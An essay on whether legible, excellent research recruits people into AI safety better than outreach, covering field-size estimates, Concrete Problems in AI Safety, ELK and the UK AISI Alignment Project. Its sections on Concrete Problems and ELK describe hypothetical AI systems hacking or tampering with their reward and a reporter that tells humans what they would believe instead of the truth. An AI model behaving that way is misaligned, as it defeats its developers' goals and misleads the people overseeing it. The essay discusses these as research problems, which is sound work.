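# Excellent research as a way to grow the field of AI safety

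## The claim and the field it is about

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, especially the catastrophic harm that very capable systems might do. In the technical part of the field, researchers try to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend (alignment), to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it (mechanistic interpretability), or to test what a system can do before anyone relies on it (evaluation). The rest, called AI governance, concerns laws, company policies and international agreements. One technical problem is that developers train current models partly on human feedback, in which people rate the models' answers. As Aschenbrenner (2023) pointed out in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, this method fails once the answers become too complicated for people to check.

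Field-building, which funders also call capacity-building, is work meant to increase the number, skill or coordination of people in a field. In AI safety it mostly takes the form of outreach, such as courses, student groups, fellowships, events, career advice and popular writing. BlueDot Impact, for instance, runs courses on AI safety, and the MATS fellowship pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Direct research is work on the field's own problems, done mainly to produce results. The two overlap, since a professor who writes a paper with students is also training researchers.

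Some people in AI safety think the best way to bring talented researchers into the field is to do excellent research that outsiders can understand and build on. This research should be legible, meaning that an outsider with general training can understand its question and method and judge whether it succeeded. For example, a doctoral student in machine learning who has never thought about AI catastrophe should be able to read the paper and see what it achieved and what to try next.

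### Three versions of the claim

Three claims of very different strength are easily confused here. The modest claim is that research also brings people into the field. The comparative claim is that excellent research recruits better than outreach per unit of effort, so that a year spent on a good paper brings in more able people than a year spent on a course. The universal claim is that excellent research is the best recruiter for nearly everyone, from first-year students to mid-career engineers.

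Almost nobody disputes the modest claim, not even people who do outreach for a living. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that urges readers to take up field-building, accepts in its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* that direct work can also grow the field. Its example is an academic who mostly does research and still trains dozens of students. Asya Bergal, who makes grants for outreach at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, also accepts in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) that direct work can help by creating evidence that an area contains important work to do.

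The dispute is therefore over the comparative and universal claims, which need a different kind of evidence. If a researcher reports having joined the field after reading a certain paper, that supports only the modest claim. Supporting the comparative claim would also require knowing what the same effort would have achieved if it had gone into teaching.

Research could draw people into AI safety in three ways. First, a paper can turn a vague worry about AI into a workable problem, with a dataset, a measure of success and an obvious first experiment. A research agenda does this for many problems, giving reasons to work on them and suggesting first steps. Second, strong results can make the field respectable enough that a student or professor can join it without looking foolish to colleagues. Third, a piece of research can become what the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called an exemplar,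 which others learn from by applying its methods to new cases before they can state the rules behind them.

The main objection to growing the field through excellent research is that ideas spread slowly without teachers. Researchers who expect very powerful AI within a few years may not have time to wait for readers to find their papers and work out the rest alone. But teaching is also limited by mentor capacity, the number of newcomers that experienced researchers can train at one time.

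### Who has defended it

In *AI Governance* (2020), an early and careful defence of the claim, the political scientist Allan Dafoe contrasted two ways of valuing research. On the "product model", funders pay for written answers to specific questions, as they do when they support work on a vaccine. On the "field building model", most of the value comes from developing researchers' competence, giving thoughtful people prestige, widening the network, and screening, training and placing junior staff. Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from these field-building benefits. He added that even someone who wants them most may do best to emphasise good research products, much as governments award science grants on the merits of the research but justify the spending by the skilled people and spin-off companies that result.

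That is weaker than the universal claim. Dafoe wrote only that it "may" be best, and the 80% is his own estimate, which has no data behind it and applies to governance research. His list of benefits also includes training and placing junior researchers, which many people would count as outreach. He defends research as the way to build the field, but his version of research includes a good deal of teaching.

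Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, expressed a similar hope for technical work in 2023. In a short forum post on the debate over pausing AI development, he imagined AI safety as the community that knows cutting-edge models best, where the smartest young machine learning researchers keep turning up because it is the place to go "if you want to nerd out about the models". He went further in the discussion under his essay *Defining alignment research*, arguing that the best way to exhort researchers is mostly to "nerd-snipe" them, or catch their curiosity with a problem they cannot leave alone. He added that this takes a research community with a genuine interest in its topics.

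This comes close to the comparative claim, but Ngo contrasts curiosity with moral appeals and hardly compares papers with courses. A good course can nerd-snipe people too, and the community he imagines runs hackathons, which are outreach. He also agreed, when a reader pressed him, that the 2023 scenario was an intuition pump.

In an interview printed with Bergal's post, Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, a non-profit that does technical safety research, described MATS and Redwood as two philosophies of how to get more such research done. He thought it very unclear which had worked better. MATS looked "at the very least competitive" to him, and he said that any heuristic that would have told people not to work on MATS in its early days "seems to have gotten wrecked by posterity". Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, rejected the choice between the two. He called research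 and capacity-building complementary and wanted researchers to spend more of their time on capacity-building. Bergal collected these remarks to support her own case, so they are not a fair sample of opinion. Still, Shlegeris did not claim that the research-first approach had worked better, even though Redwood represents that approach in his comparison.

Bergal's view is nearly the opposite of the comparative claim. She thinks that many recent hires at research and policy organisations could found or help lead a capacity-building organisation, and would do more good that way, though she says she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. Hardly anyone has defended the universal claim in print. People have instead defended the modest claim, with a lean towards the comparative one.

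### How large the field is

According to 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time to reduce risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. It describes this as growth of 3,000%, which is roughly 50% a year. The 2017 figure comes from Benjamin Todd and the 2025 figure from Stephen McAleese, so they cannot be used to check McAleese's work.

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, listed organisations he found through Google searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and guessed how many full-time equivalents each employed (two people at half time make one). He estimated a total of about 1,100 for 2025, with 600 on technical work and 500 on everything else. His estimate for 2022 had been 300 and 100. Aschenbrenner also gives the figure of 300, which he took from a then-recent post, and compares it with perhaps 100,000 machine learning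 researchers overall.

McAleese also fitted curves to the data from 2010 to 2025, which give annual growth of 21% for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. Growth was slow in the decade before 2020, then rapid on the technical side. The technical rate is close to the 26% a year implied by a doubling in three years. But going from 100 to 500 non-technical staff in three years would take growth of about 70% a year, more than twice the fitted rate, so a good part of that jump probably comes from a more complete list of organisations.

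Readers of the post found other faults. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 people, not the 10 McAleese listed. More importantly, he objected that McAleese had counted only the staff of self-described AI safety organisations, which leaves out many academics and several Chinese groups. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said McAleese had counted too many people there, since perhaps a quarter of the 25 he listed did relevant work. McAleese largely accepted both points. His technical list also includes MATS and Constellation, a research centre that runs fellowships and workshops. They have 38 staff between them, so some of the people he counted as technical do outreach.

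The available figures for 2026 are partial, but they suggest that 1,100 was too low. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by two field-building organisations that about 2,000 research fellows and about 300 other fellows will go through training programmes during the year. It also reports that nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's former students now work full-time in AI safety. If McAleese's total were right, almost everyone in the field would have taken a BlueDot course. More likely, his list misses many people or BlueDot defines a safety job more broadly.

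Conference papers provide a measure independent of McAleese. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten machine learning, language processing and AI ethics conferences by title and abstract. Under a fairly narrow definition that excludes general work on reliability, the number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. The turning point came between 2023 and 2024, when the count rose from 160 to 580.

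The number of papers thus grew eightfold from 2023 to 2025, while McAleese's growth rate would have enlarged the technical workforce by less than half. Most of the additional papers probably came from people outside the safety organisations, many of them machine learning researchers trying out a new subject. These people count as entrants only if they go on to do sustained work in the field, rather than citing it or publishing in it once. Silva's method picks up academics whom McAleese missed, but it cannot distinguish people who stay in the field from those who publish a single paper. It also misses researchers who don't publish at conferences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a journalistic account of the field, reports that safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to spend time writing papers.

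### Why growth cannot settle the matter

Every plausible cause of the field's rapid growth was growing at the same time. McAleese's list gives 2021 as the founding year of Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which all do direct research. It gives the same year for MATS and Constellation, and BlueDot started then too. Funding was also growing, and Bergal's team alone gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The rise in headcount therefore fits both the view that papers drew people in and the view that fellowships did.

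AI safety has also grown partly because AI as a whole has grown. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all the long-run growth in computer science papers to growth in the number of active authors, and finds that AI-related subfields supplied about 70% of the increase in preprints between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. Silva's percentages account for this growth because they measure safety papers as a share of all accepted papers, and that share still rose about thirteenfold. They don't rule out the possibility that better AI made people more interested in safety in particular. The sharp rise after 2023 followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with a delay about as long as it takes to do a project and get it through review. People who turned to safety in those months may have read a striking paper or taken a course, but they had almost certainly used a chatbot too, and any of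 these may have prompted their interest.

AI progress can even be mistaken for one of the ways research grows the field. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2023 that alignment was becoming a "real science" as systems advanced, because researchers could now run experiments where they once had only thought experiments. On that account, many of the workable problems came from the models. A clever paper might have pointed to a problem, but five years earlier researchers would have had no suitable system to study it on.

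80,000 Hours credits some of the field's growth to large language models but, citing a Coefficient Giving survey, doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active field-building. A growth curve can't confirm or refute this, because it doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Advocates of research face the same problem when they credit research with the field's growth.

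Both sides need to count counterfactual entrants, meaning people who would not have joined, or would have joined much later, without the influence in question. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that a career grant and a fellowship had made him useful much faster, but that he "probably would've eventually found my way" into the work regardless. He is a counterfactual entrant for those programmes if they saved him three years, but if they saved him only three months, they helped someone who was coming anyway. McAleese's spreadsheet would show one more full-time worker in either case.

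## How a paper gives outsiders a problem to work on

Many people in machine learning accept that powerful AI could become dangerous but don't know what they could do about it. A paper might lead such a person to enter AI safety when they otherwise wouldn't have, by giving them a problem to start on. To turn the worry into a problem with a test of success and a first experiment, researchers have to restate it in terms an existing discipline uses and split it into parts small enough for a single project, and then somebody else has to take it up.

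*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was an attempt to give outsiders research problems about accidents in machine learning. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory.

### From a worry to an experiment

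The group wanted to change how people talked about AI risk. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* similarly argues that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, and that such scenarios can make the discussion less precise. From the start, the group also wanted to recruit researchers. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Greg Brockman wrote that many machine learning researchers had wondered "just how much safety research can be done today". They hoped the five problems would inspire more people to work on safety.

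Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recorded Amodei's account two months later. Amodei had looked for existing work on how learning systems go wrong and found it scattered across largely unrelated literatures, much of it older than the recent advances in neural networks. He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who came from outside machine learning and warned about AI smarter than humans. He found them thought-provoking, but believed researchers should stick for now to the kinds of systems people were building. The paper was meant to fill the gap between these two bodies of work by reviewing past research and setting an agenda for the future.

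The restatement begins by defining an accident as harmful, unintended behaviour that arises because designers chose the wrong objective function (the formula that scores how well a system is doing), took too little care over how the system learns, or made some other mistake in building it. Amodei and colleagues then sort accidents by where the process went wrong and illustrate each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

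| What goes wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is faster |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it finds no mess |
| The right objective is too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can't ask about every object |
| The objective is right but the robot is still learning | Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
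| The objective is right but the robot has left its training environment | Distributional shift | Use office habits on a factory floor |

Reward hacking shows how the paper gets from naming a problem to an experiment. A system hacks its reward when it finds an easy way to score highly that meets the literal objective but defeats its purpose. Amodei and colleagues described six general causes, in answer to the objection that each case is just one designer's mistake and so not a research topic. One cause is that designers can often reward only what a robot perceives, so a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut its eyes. Another is that a measure may stop tracking the goal once a system optimizes hard for it. For instance, good cleaning normally uses a lot of bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. A third is that some physical device has to compute the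 reward, and a capable enough agent could tamper with the device.

If many failures share a cause, a remedy for that cause is worth a paper. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists ten possible remedies for reward hacking, such as deliberately planting loopholes that set off an alarm when an agent exploits them. It presents these ideas as preliminary, which left newcomers the work of developing them.

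For a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues proposed using the "delusion box" from earlier theoretical work, an add-on to a simulated world that lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it appears to receive a high reward. Researchers can attach one to any environment for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Amodei and colleagues thought it would be more valuable to build worlds where such distortion is possible without an add-on, such as a physics simulation in which an agent could alter the light around it. A learning method would succeed if its agents did the real task across many such worlds instead of distorting their perceptions.

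"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested a simple experiment for studying side effects. A researcher builds a toy world where an agent must move a block, fills it with vases, rearranges them at random for every attempt, and checks whether the agent learns to avoid them without being told to. A doctoral student could have started on this in 2016 without holding any view about superintelligence.

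### Who took the problems up

Other researchers soon built tests along these lines. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one from AI Safety Gridworlds, a suite of small simulated environments. In this task, which is close to the vase problem and has a clear way to fail, the agent must get from one place to another without putting its surroundings into an irreversible state.

Researchers outside mainstream machine learning also took up the list. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) uses the five problems as a framework for evolutionary computation, which develops solutions through variation and selection. Negative side effects were often impossible in that field's experiments because the robots could not damage anything important. The paper argues that this would change once evolved agents worked in the open world or around people, and proposes letting humans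 guide the selection. An agenda needs specialists who check which of its problems apply in their own field.

Some of the 2016 paper's terms are still in use, although the research has moved on from the experiments it proposed. As a first step on scalable oversight, the paper suggested having an agent learn Atari games while seeing its true score only a few times. The British government research agenda described below still has a section with "scalable oversight" in its title, but the section is mostly about newer methods, such as having AI systems debate each other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) credits the 2016 paper with turning Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's philosophical concerns into a technical agenda.

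This is good evidence that the paper shaped what people worked on, but much weaker evidence that it brought people in. The early praise came from people who already cared about AI risk. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed "a milestone in setting concrete research objectives" on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know how tractable the problem was. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, and disclosed that four of the paper's authors were its friends and technical advisors. He also said the paper showed what sort of research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. A student who picked up one of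 the five problems that summer could therefore have been attracted as much by the prospect of funding as by the paper's argument.

Amodei's own interest in safety came from his work rather than from a paper. He told Conn that it grew while he was building neural networks at Baidu and Google. He had seen speech recognisers do almost as well as people on clean recordings but fail badly on accents and background noise, and Google's photo software label people of colour as gorillas. A researcher with the same concerns might have found the 2016 list very useful, but probably would have had those concerns without it.

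The paper's main attraction is that its problems overlap with ordinary machine learning research, but this also makes it hard to count the people it brought into AI safety. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, jefftk (2017) reports that Amodei thought the most valuable safety research also helps with today's problems, and that people can do it just like any other machine learning research. That makes it easy to begin, but someone who works on distributional shift to improve a speech recogniser can publish on one of the paper's five problems without ever joining AI safety.

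### Why a test of success attracts people

In machine learning, defining a test of success may matter more than any other step. Researchers make much of their progress by improving scores on shared benchmarks, which combine a dataset or simulated environment with a scoring rule. Scores let strangers compare two methods without trusting either inventor. They also make small improvements visible, so a newcomer can prove that a modest contribution is real. One good benchmark can get dozens of unconnected groups working on the same question without any of them needing to meet the people who created it.

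In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt built much of an agenda around this idea. Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on the 2016 paper. The four observed that researchers accept that safety is important but often can't tell which problems to prioritise or how to make progress. They responded with a new list of problems in four areas: making models robust, monitoring them for hazards, aligning them with human values, and using machine learning to reduce risks in how people handle these systems, such as cyberattacks. For each topic they gave a motivation and some research directions, many of which are requests for someone to build a test.

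On robustness, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" pointed out that even stop signs appear in many odd forms. One may be printed on the side of a bus, or a traffic officer may be holding one upside down, in which case a driver should ignore it. The paper called for benchmarks made of rare and extreme events like these, and favoured changes that cause large drops in accuracy over mild ones. On monitoring, it noted that detectors meant to flag unfamiliar images still could not reliably flag random noise, a problem specific enough for a graduate student to take up as a project.

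A benchmark draws researchers to the problem its designers chose, which may be the wrong one. Hendrycks and colleagues warned against paying too much attention to any one simplification. Their example was research on inputs designed to fool a model, which mostly assumes that an attacker can make only tiny changes. Some problems, including the next case, can't have a benchmark because nobody can collect the relevant data.

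### A puzzle with prize money

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on alignment. In its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK), ARC asked how to train a model to honestly report what it knows. In the report's example, an AI system called the predictor watches a diamond in a vault through a camera and forecasts what will happen next. A second component, the reporter, answers questions about what the predictor knows. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show that it is still there, the predictor may work out that the diamond is gone, while a person watching the screen sees nothing wrong.

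The reporter might learn either of two ways to answer questions. It might translate the predictor's knowledge faithfully and answer that the diamond is gone, or it might work out what a human watching the screen would believe and answer that the diamond is safe. Both ways give the same answers in every case that people can judge correctly, so rewarding correct answers doesn't determine which one it learns. The puzzle is to find a training method that reliably produces a reporter that answers honestly.

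The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no benchmark for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), so it tested proposals with a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it fails. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* announced a contest for early 2022. A strategy could win $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had published so far, even if a new one would defeat it. An idea could earn $50,000 if ARC had not considered it and it either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC wrote that a major purpose was to support people in "understanding the problem well enough to start contributing", and it encouraged questions, however dumb. Entrants needed no computing power or laboratory. Karnofsky, who took part, estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest.

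By mid-January ARC had evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. A month later the total had reached 197 proposals. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that 32 of them won between $5,000 and $20,000 and another 24 got honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for $274,000 in all. No entry won the $50,000 prize. Some submissions contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

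That convergence is disappointing if ARC wanted new ideas, but it is encouraging evidence that outsiders could understand the report. Many people read a difficult theoretical report and, in a few weeks, arrived at roughly the same ideas as the specialists who wrote it. ARC judged that 32 proposals got past all the published counterexamples, though it described these decisions as "fuzzy judgment calls".

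The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, offers a rough comparison. It rewarded good work on alignment in general and did not set a particular problem. Its four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, so ELK attracted about twice as many in two months as the earlier prize did in total. A well-defined problem probably helped, but the field had also grown in between, and a lack of prestige hurt the earlier prize.

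Not all of the winners were newcomers. Victoria Krakovna, who had praised *Concrete Problems* in 2016, shared a prize with two colleagues. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000 in the first round if he had not been on ARC's board. Others look more like people the contest might have helped. Adam Jermyn, who won with Nicholas Schiefer for an idea about compressing the predictor's state, also published a proposal for a training method in 2022 that the British agenda still cites. In the comments on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, another entrant reported many dead ends but also having understood "a few basics of modern ML in the process", which may or may not lead to a career.

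One case comes close to showing that ELK brought in someone who would not otherwise have entered the field. A participant who had recently moved to Berkeley invited a friend to come and work on ELK together. The friend came, stayed to train in technical safety, and was later a research resident at Anthropic. The participant's best guess was that this had sped the friend up a great deal. ELK gave the two of them something to work on, but the friend came because somebody she knew asked her to, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to ELK. People in Berkeley were also holding weekend retreats on ELK and discussing training strategies over dinner, while several community-building efforts were expanding. Anyone who entered the field through ELK that winter may well have been influenced by a good deal of outreach too.

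ELK also shows that a clear test isn't enough. Readers complained that the report was long and dense, and many couldn't tell whether a solution would solve alignment or only part of it. A person can enjoy a puzzle for two months without learning why it matters. The cleaning robot, though a silly example, made that easier to understand.

### Problems written for other disciplines

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has tried a more systematic version. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, combines grants with an agenda that describes problems in the terms other disciplines use. One chapter of that agenda, *Learning Theory*, is for learning theorists, who study mathematically how systems learn from data. It presents misalignment as a kind of learning failure, in which a model does well by the measure used in training but acts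 unsafely in a different setting. Learning theorists call this topic generalisation and already have many results about it.

Each part of the chapter briefly summarizes a problem, explains why it matters, lists subproblems with an existing literature, then lists questions on which AISI knew of no prior work, and ends with suggested reading. One of the questions without known prior work is how quickly models forget safety constraints as developers keep training them, and whether anyone can prove an upper limit on the rate. A theorist can decide within minutes whether that question is worth spending a month on. The chapter specifies far fewer first experiments than *Concrete Problems* did, perhaps because its readers are used to choosing their own.

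AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published in February 2026, reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. By then, the project's total funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI planned to open a second round in the summer.

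The three projects that AISI chose to highlight differ a good deal in how far they bring outsiders into the field. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, are economists of the sort the agenda was written to reach. LawZero is a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design, so its grant pays for work already inside the field. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network during training) that Silverstein had already helped to develop and that may make training more predictable. They will also study whether a change to the network's design can speed up training and improve performance, a goal shared by many researchers with no interest in safety. This grant might lead to sustained work on alignment, or it might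 fund an existing research programme under a new heading.

It is difficult to separate the appeal of the agenda from the appeal of the money. In *AI grant results*, Tegmark (2015) reported that about 300 teams applied for a total of roughly $100 million when the Future of Life Institute offered safety grants funded by Elon Musk. They applied at short notice, on an unusual topic, fifteen months before *Concrete Problems* came out. The subject was already partly defined, since Max Tegmark co-wrote a list of research priorities that appeared in a journal later that year. Still, hundreds of teams were willing to work on AI safety before *Concrete Problems* gave them the example of the cleaning robot, so 800 applications a decade later, in a far larger field, do not clearly show that the agenda succeeded in attracting researchers.

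AISI's rejected applicants could provide better evidence than its grantees of whether alignment problems attract researchers without the money. More than 700 teams wrote alignment proposals and received no funding. If many of them continue the work anyway, the problems themselves must interest them. If nearly all return to their previous work, the money was probably the main attraction. The 41 teams that were shortlisted but not funded would make the fairest comparison, since their proposals were close in quality to the winning ones.

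### Citing, publishing and joining

Citations, the usual evidence that a paper mattered, are a poor measure of recruitment because a researcher can cite a paper in one sentence without working on its problem. Counting the people who publish on the topic is better, and the available counts give only modest support to the idea that papers recruit outsiders by giving them a problem to work on.

For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas, including ethics and privacy. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. They found a significant increase in activity since 2015, the year before *Concrete Problems*. Interpretability, which was not one of the five problems in that paper, contributed most to the growth. The search areas did include three of the five, namely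 reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift. At the end of 2019, Juric and colleagues still described all three as emerging, and reward hacking as getting less attention than other topics.

If the 2016 paper had quickly attracted many researchers to its problems, some sign of it should have appeared in those figures. The search could have missed people, though. Juric and colleagues acknowledged that their queries might overcount or undercount, that much interesting work in the area appeared only on blogs, and that some organisations chose not to publish. They also did not search for side effects or scalable oversight. Their data are evidence against a fast and large effect, but a slow one is still possible.

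Even a clear jump in 2016 would have had several possible causes, because the paper came out at a crowded moment:

- In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the idea of catastrophic AI to a wide readership.
- In early 2015 the Musk-funded grants put money behind the subject.
- OpenAI started later that year. By 2017, as 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) notes, it had $1 billion at its disposal and ranked among the most elite groups in machine learning. Amodei himself moved there within weeks of publishing the paper.
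- In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players.
- In June 2016, barely two weeks before the paper, DeepMind announced work with Oxford researchers on a "kill switch" for AI systems, according to eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems*.
- The White House held four symposia on AI that summer. Conn watched all of them, and noticed that researchers who insisted on discussing only short-term issues kept describing problems of control and transparency in their own work.

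More recent data suggest that publishing a paper often doesn't mean joining the field. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out those on AI safety or AI ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors, of whom only 4,564, or 22%, had two or more papers in the set. If sustained work requires at least two papers, counting every author would overstate the number of entrants more than fourfold.

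The true share of people who stay is probably higher than 22%. Anyone whose first paper appeared in 2025 had almost no time to write another, and the set lacks that year's proceedings from two of the largest conferences. A researcher who took a job at a safety organisation and stopped publishing would also be counted as having left. The share is lower among authors whose papers matched only safety terms (1,233 of 9,634 had a second paper), but the comparison is unfair because each additional paper is another chance to mention an ethics term and move its author into the mixed category.

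Brief participation is also common outside AI safety. In the data for *Behind the Paper Explosion*, more than half of the people who posted a computer science preprint in 2021 posted none in 2025. The same study followed people who first published in computer science between 2010 and 2022. Among those whose first paper included an established co-author, 70.7% published again within three years, compared with 51.5% of those who started in a team made up entirely of newcomers. Established researchers may pick more promising collaborators, so the gap doesn't prove that working with them keeps people in a field. But it gives some reason to think that a group of beginners who take a good problem from a paper are less likely to stay than they would be if an experienced colleague worked on it with them.

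## How good results make a field respectable to join

A researcher who has found a good problem in AI safety still has to justify the choice to other people. A doctoral student needs papers that a hiring committee will recognise as work in its own discipline. An assistant professor up for promotion needs senior researchers elsewhere to write that the work matters. Both will spend years on the topic before they know whether it was a good choice, and their colleagues may think it is silly. A field with low standing can therefore lose people who accept its arguments and would enjoy its problems.

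AI safety used to lack respectability among academics. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their reaction to the suspicion people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

Good results might remove the suspicion that the field produces nothing, at least among colleagues who can understand them. Other colleagues look for signs of prestige, such as a prize or a well-known scientist who has started working on the subject, and these should win them over.

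### What machine learning researchers liked

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, tested which introductions to AI safety appeal to people in machine learning. Vael Gates had already interviewed 97 AI researchers about the arguments for AI risk. For this small pilot, Gates and Collin Burns picked authors at random from three leading machine learning conferences of 2021 and gave them eight essays and talks. About 28 people went through all eight and scored each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Together the three scores gave this order, from most to least preferred:

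1. Jacob Steinhardt's blog series "More is Different for AI", of which participants read the introduction and three posts
2. Gates's own talk about what AI researchers think of the risks
3. Sam Bowman's essay on why more researchers in language processing should engage with safety
4. John Schulman's "Frequent arguments about alignment"
5. Stuart Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"
6. Paul Christiano's talk on current alignment work
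7. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning
8. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from AI systems that seek power

Steinhardt scored highest on all three questions. His average for liking was 5.7, against 5.4 for Gates, but that gap could easily be luck. A reader of the study calculated that a gap at least as large would appear 29% of the time if the two were equally popular. This is a rough estimate, because it treats the scores as coming from two separate groups when the same people gave both. The written comments are more informative than the exact ranking. Participants wanted to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or extinction, and asked for material that was "realistic" and not "speculative".

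The three lowest-ranked pieces are popular in effective altruism, the charitable movement that funds much of AI safety. Gates and Burns concluded that what impresses people already in the field may not impress machine learning researchers. They asked for more short technical primers, more lists of problems that researchers could start on right away, and more published technical papers to send them.

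Participants in the pilot rated eight pieces of outreach and mostly favoured those by machine learning researchers over those by other people. None of the pieces was a research paper, so the result doesn't directly support growing the field through research.

Even that pattern has an exception, since Gates is not an AI researcher and still came second. This may be because the talk describes what other people in machine learning think, which a viewer worried about looking foolish would want to know. Participants may also have been polite about the talk because Gates was running the survey. Fame was not enough to rank highly, since Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, came only fifth.

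The design makes it hard to say more about why people had these preferences. Everyone saw the authors' names and went through the material in the same order, with Carlsmith's talk straight after Steinhardt's posts. The suggested reading times add up to three and a half hours, so the people who finished were probably more patient or more curious than most of their colleagues. Swapping the names on a few essays would show how much of the preference was for the author rather than the argument.

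A more serious problem is that researchers can like an essay without joining the field. The survey included no question about whether a piece had changed anyone's mind or plans. One reader pointed out that some of the favourites put less emphasis on extinction, while Cotra and Carlsmith, who were the most direct about it, did badly. Steinhardt's posts are mainly about how AI systems change qualitatively as they grow, and barely mention alignment, so a machine learning researcher could agree with them entirely and continue the same work.

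### Fields that went to the public first

Popular writing can damage a field's standing if it comes before the results. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, studied the history of young fields for Open Philanthropy, partly to find lessons for AI risk research. He found that ordinary methods such as workshops and fellowships often work, but that two fields hardly grew for decades.

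One was cryonics, the practice of preserving people at low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Cryonics companies had preserved only about 250 people since the 1960s. The other was molecular nanotechnology, a proposal for tiny machines that would build things by precisely bonding atoms together. Its founder, Eric Drexler, and a few others had promoted it since the mid-1980s.

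Early advocates of both ideas addressed the general public before they had done much technical work, and the media gave them plenty of attention. This irritated cryobiologists and chemists, who saw ideas without scientific backing get more coverage than their own research. Some also suspected, wrongly, that the coverage had brought in a lot of money. The advocates made things worse by speaking dismissively of these scientists, the people they most needed to recruit.

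Cryobiologists fought back hard, according to the cryonicist Mike Darwin, whose history of the conflict may well be biased. They called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. Their professional societies passed over members with ties to cryonics for promotion or asked them to resign, and changed the rules to keep new ones out. They also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. A young cryobiologist who merely found cryonics interesting would have had good reason to keep quiet about it. When President George W. Bush committed federal money to nanotechnology in 2003, the programme largely left Drexler out and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

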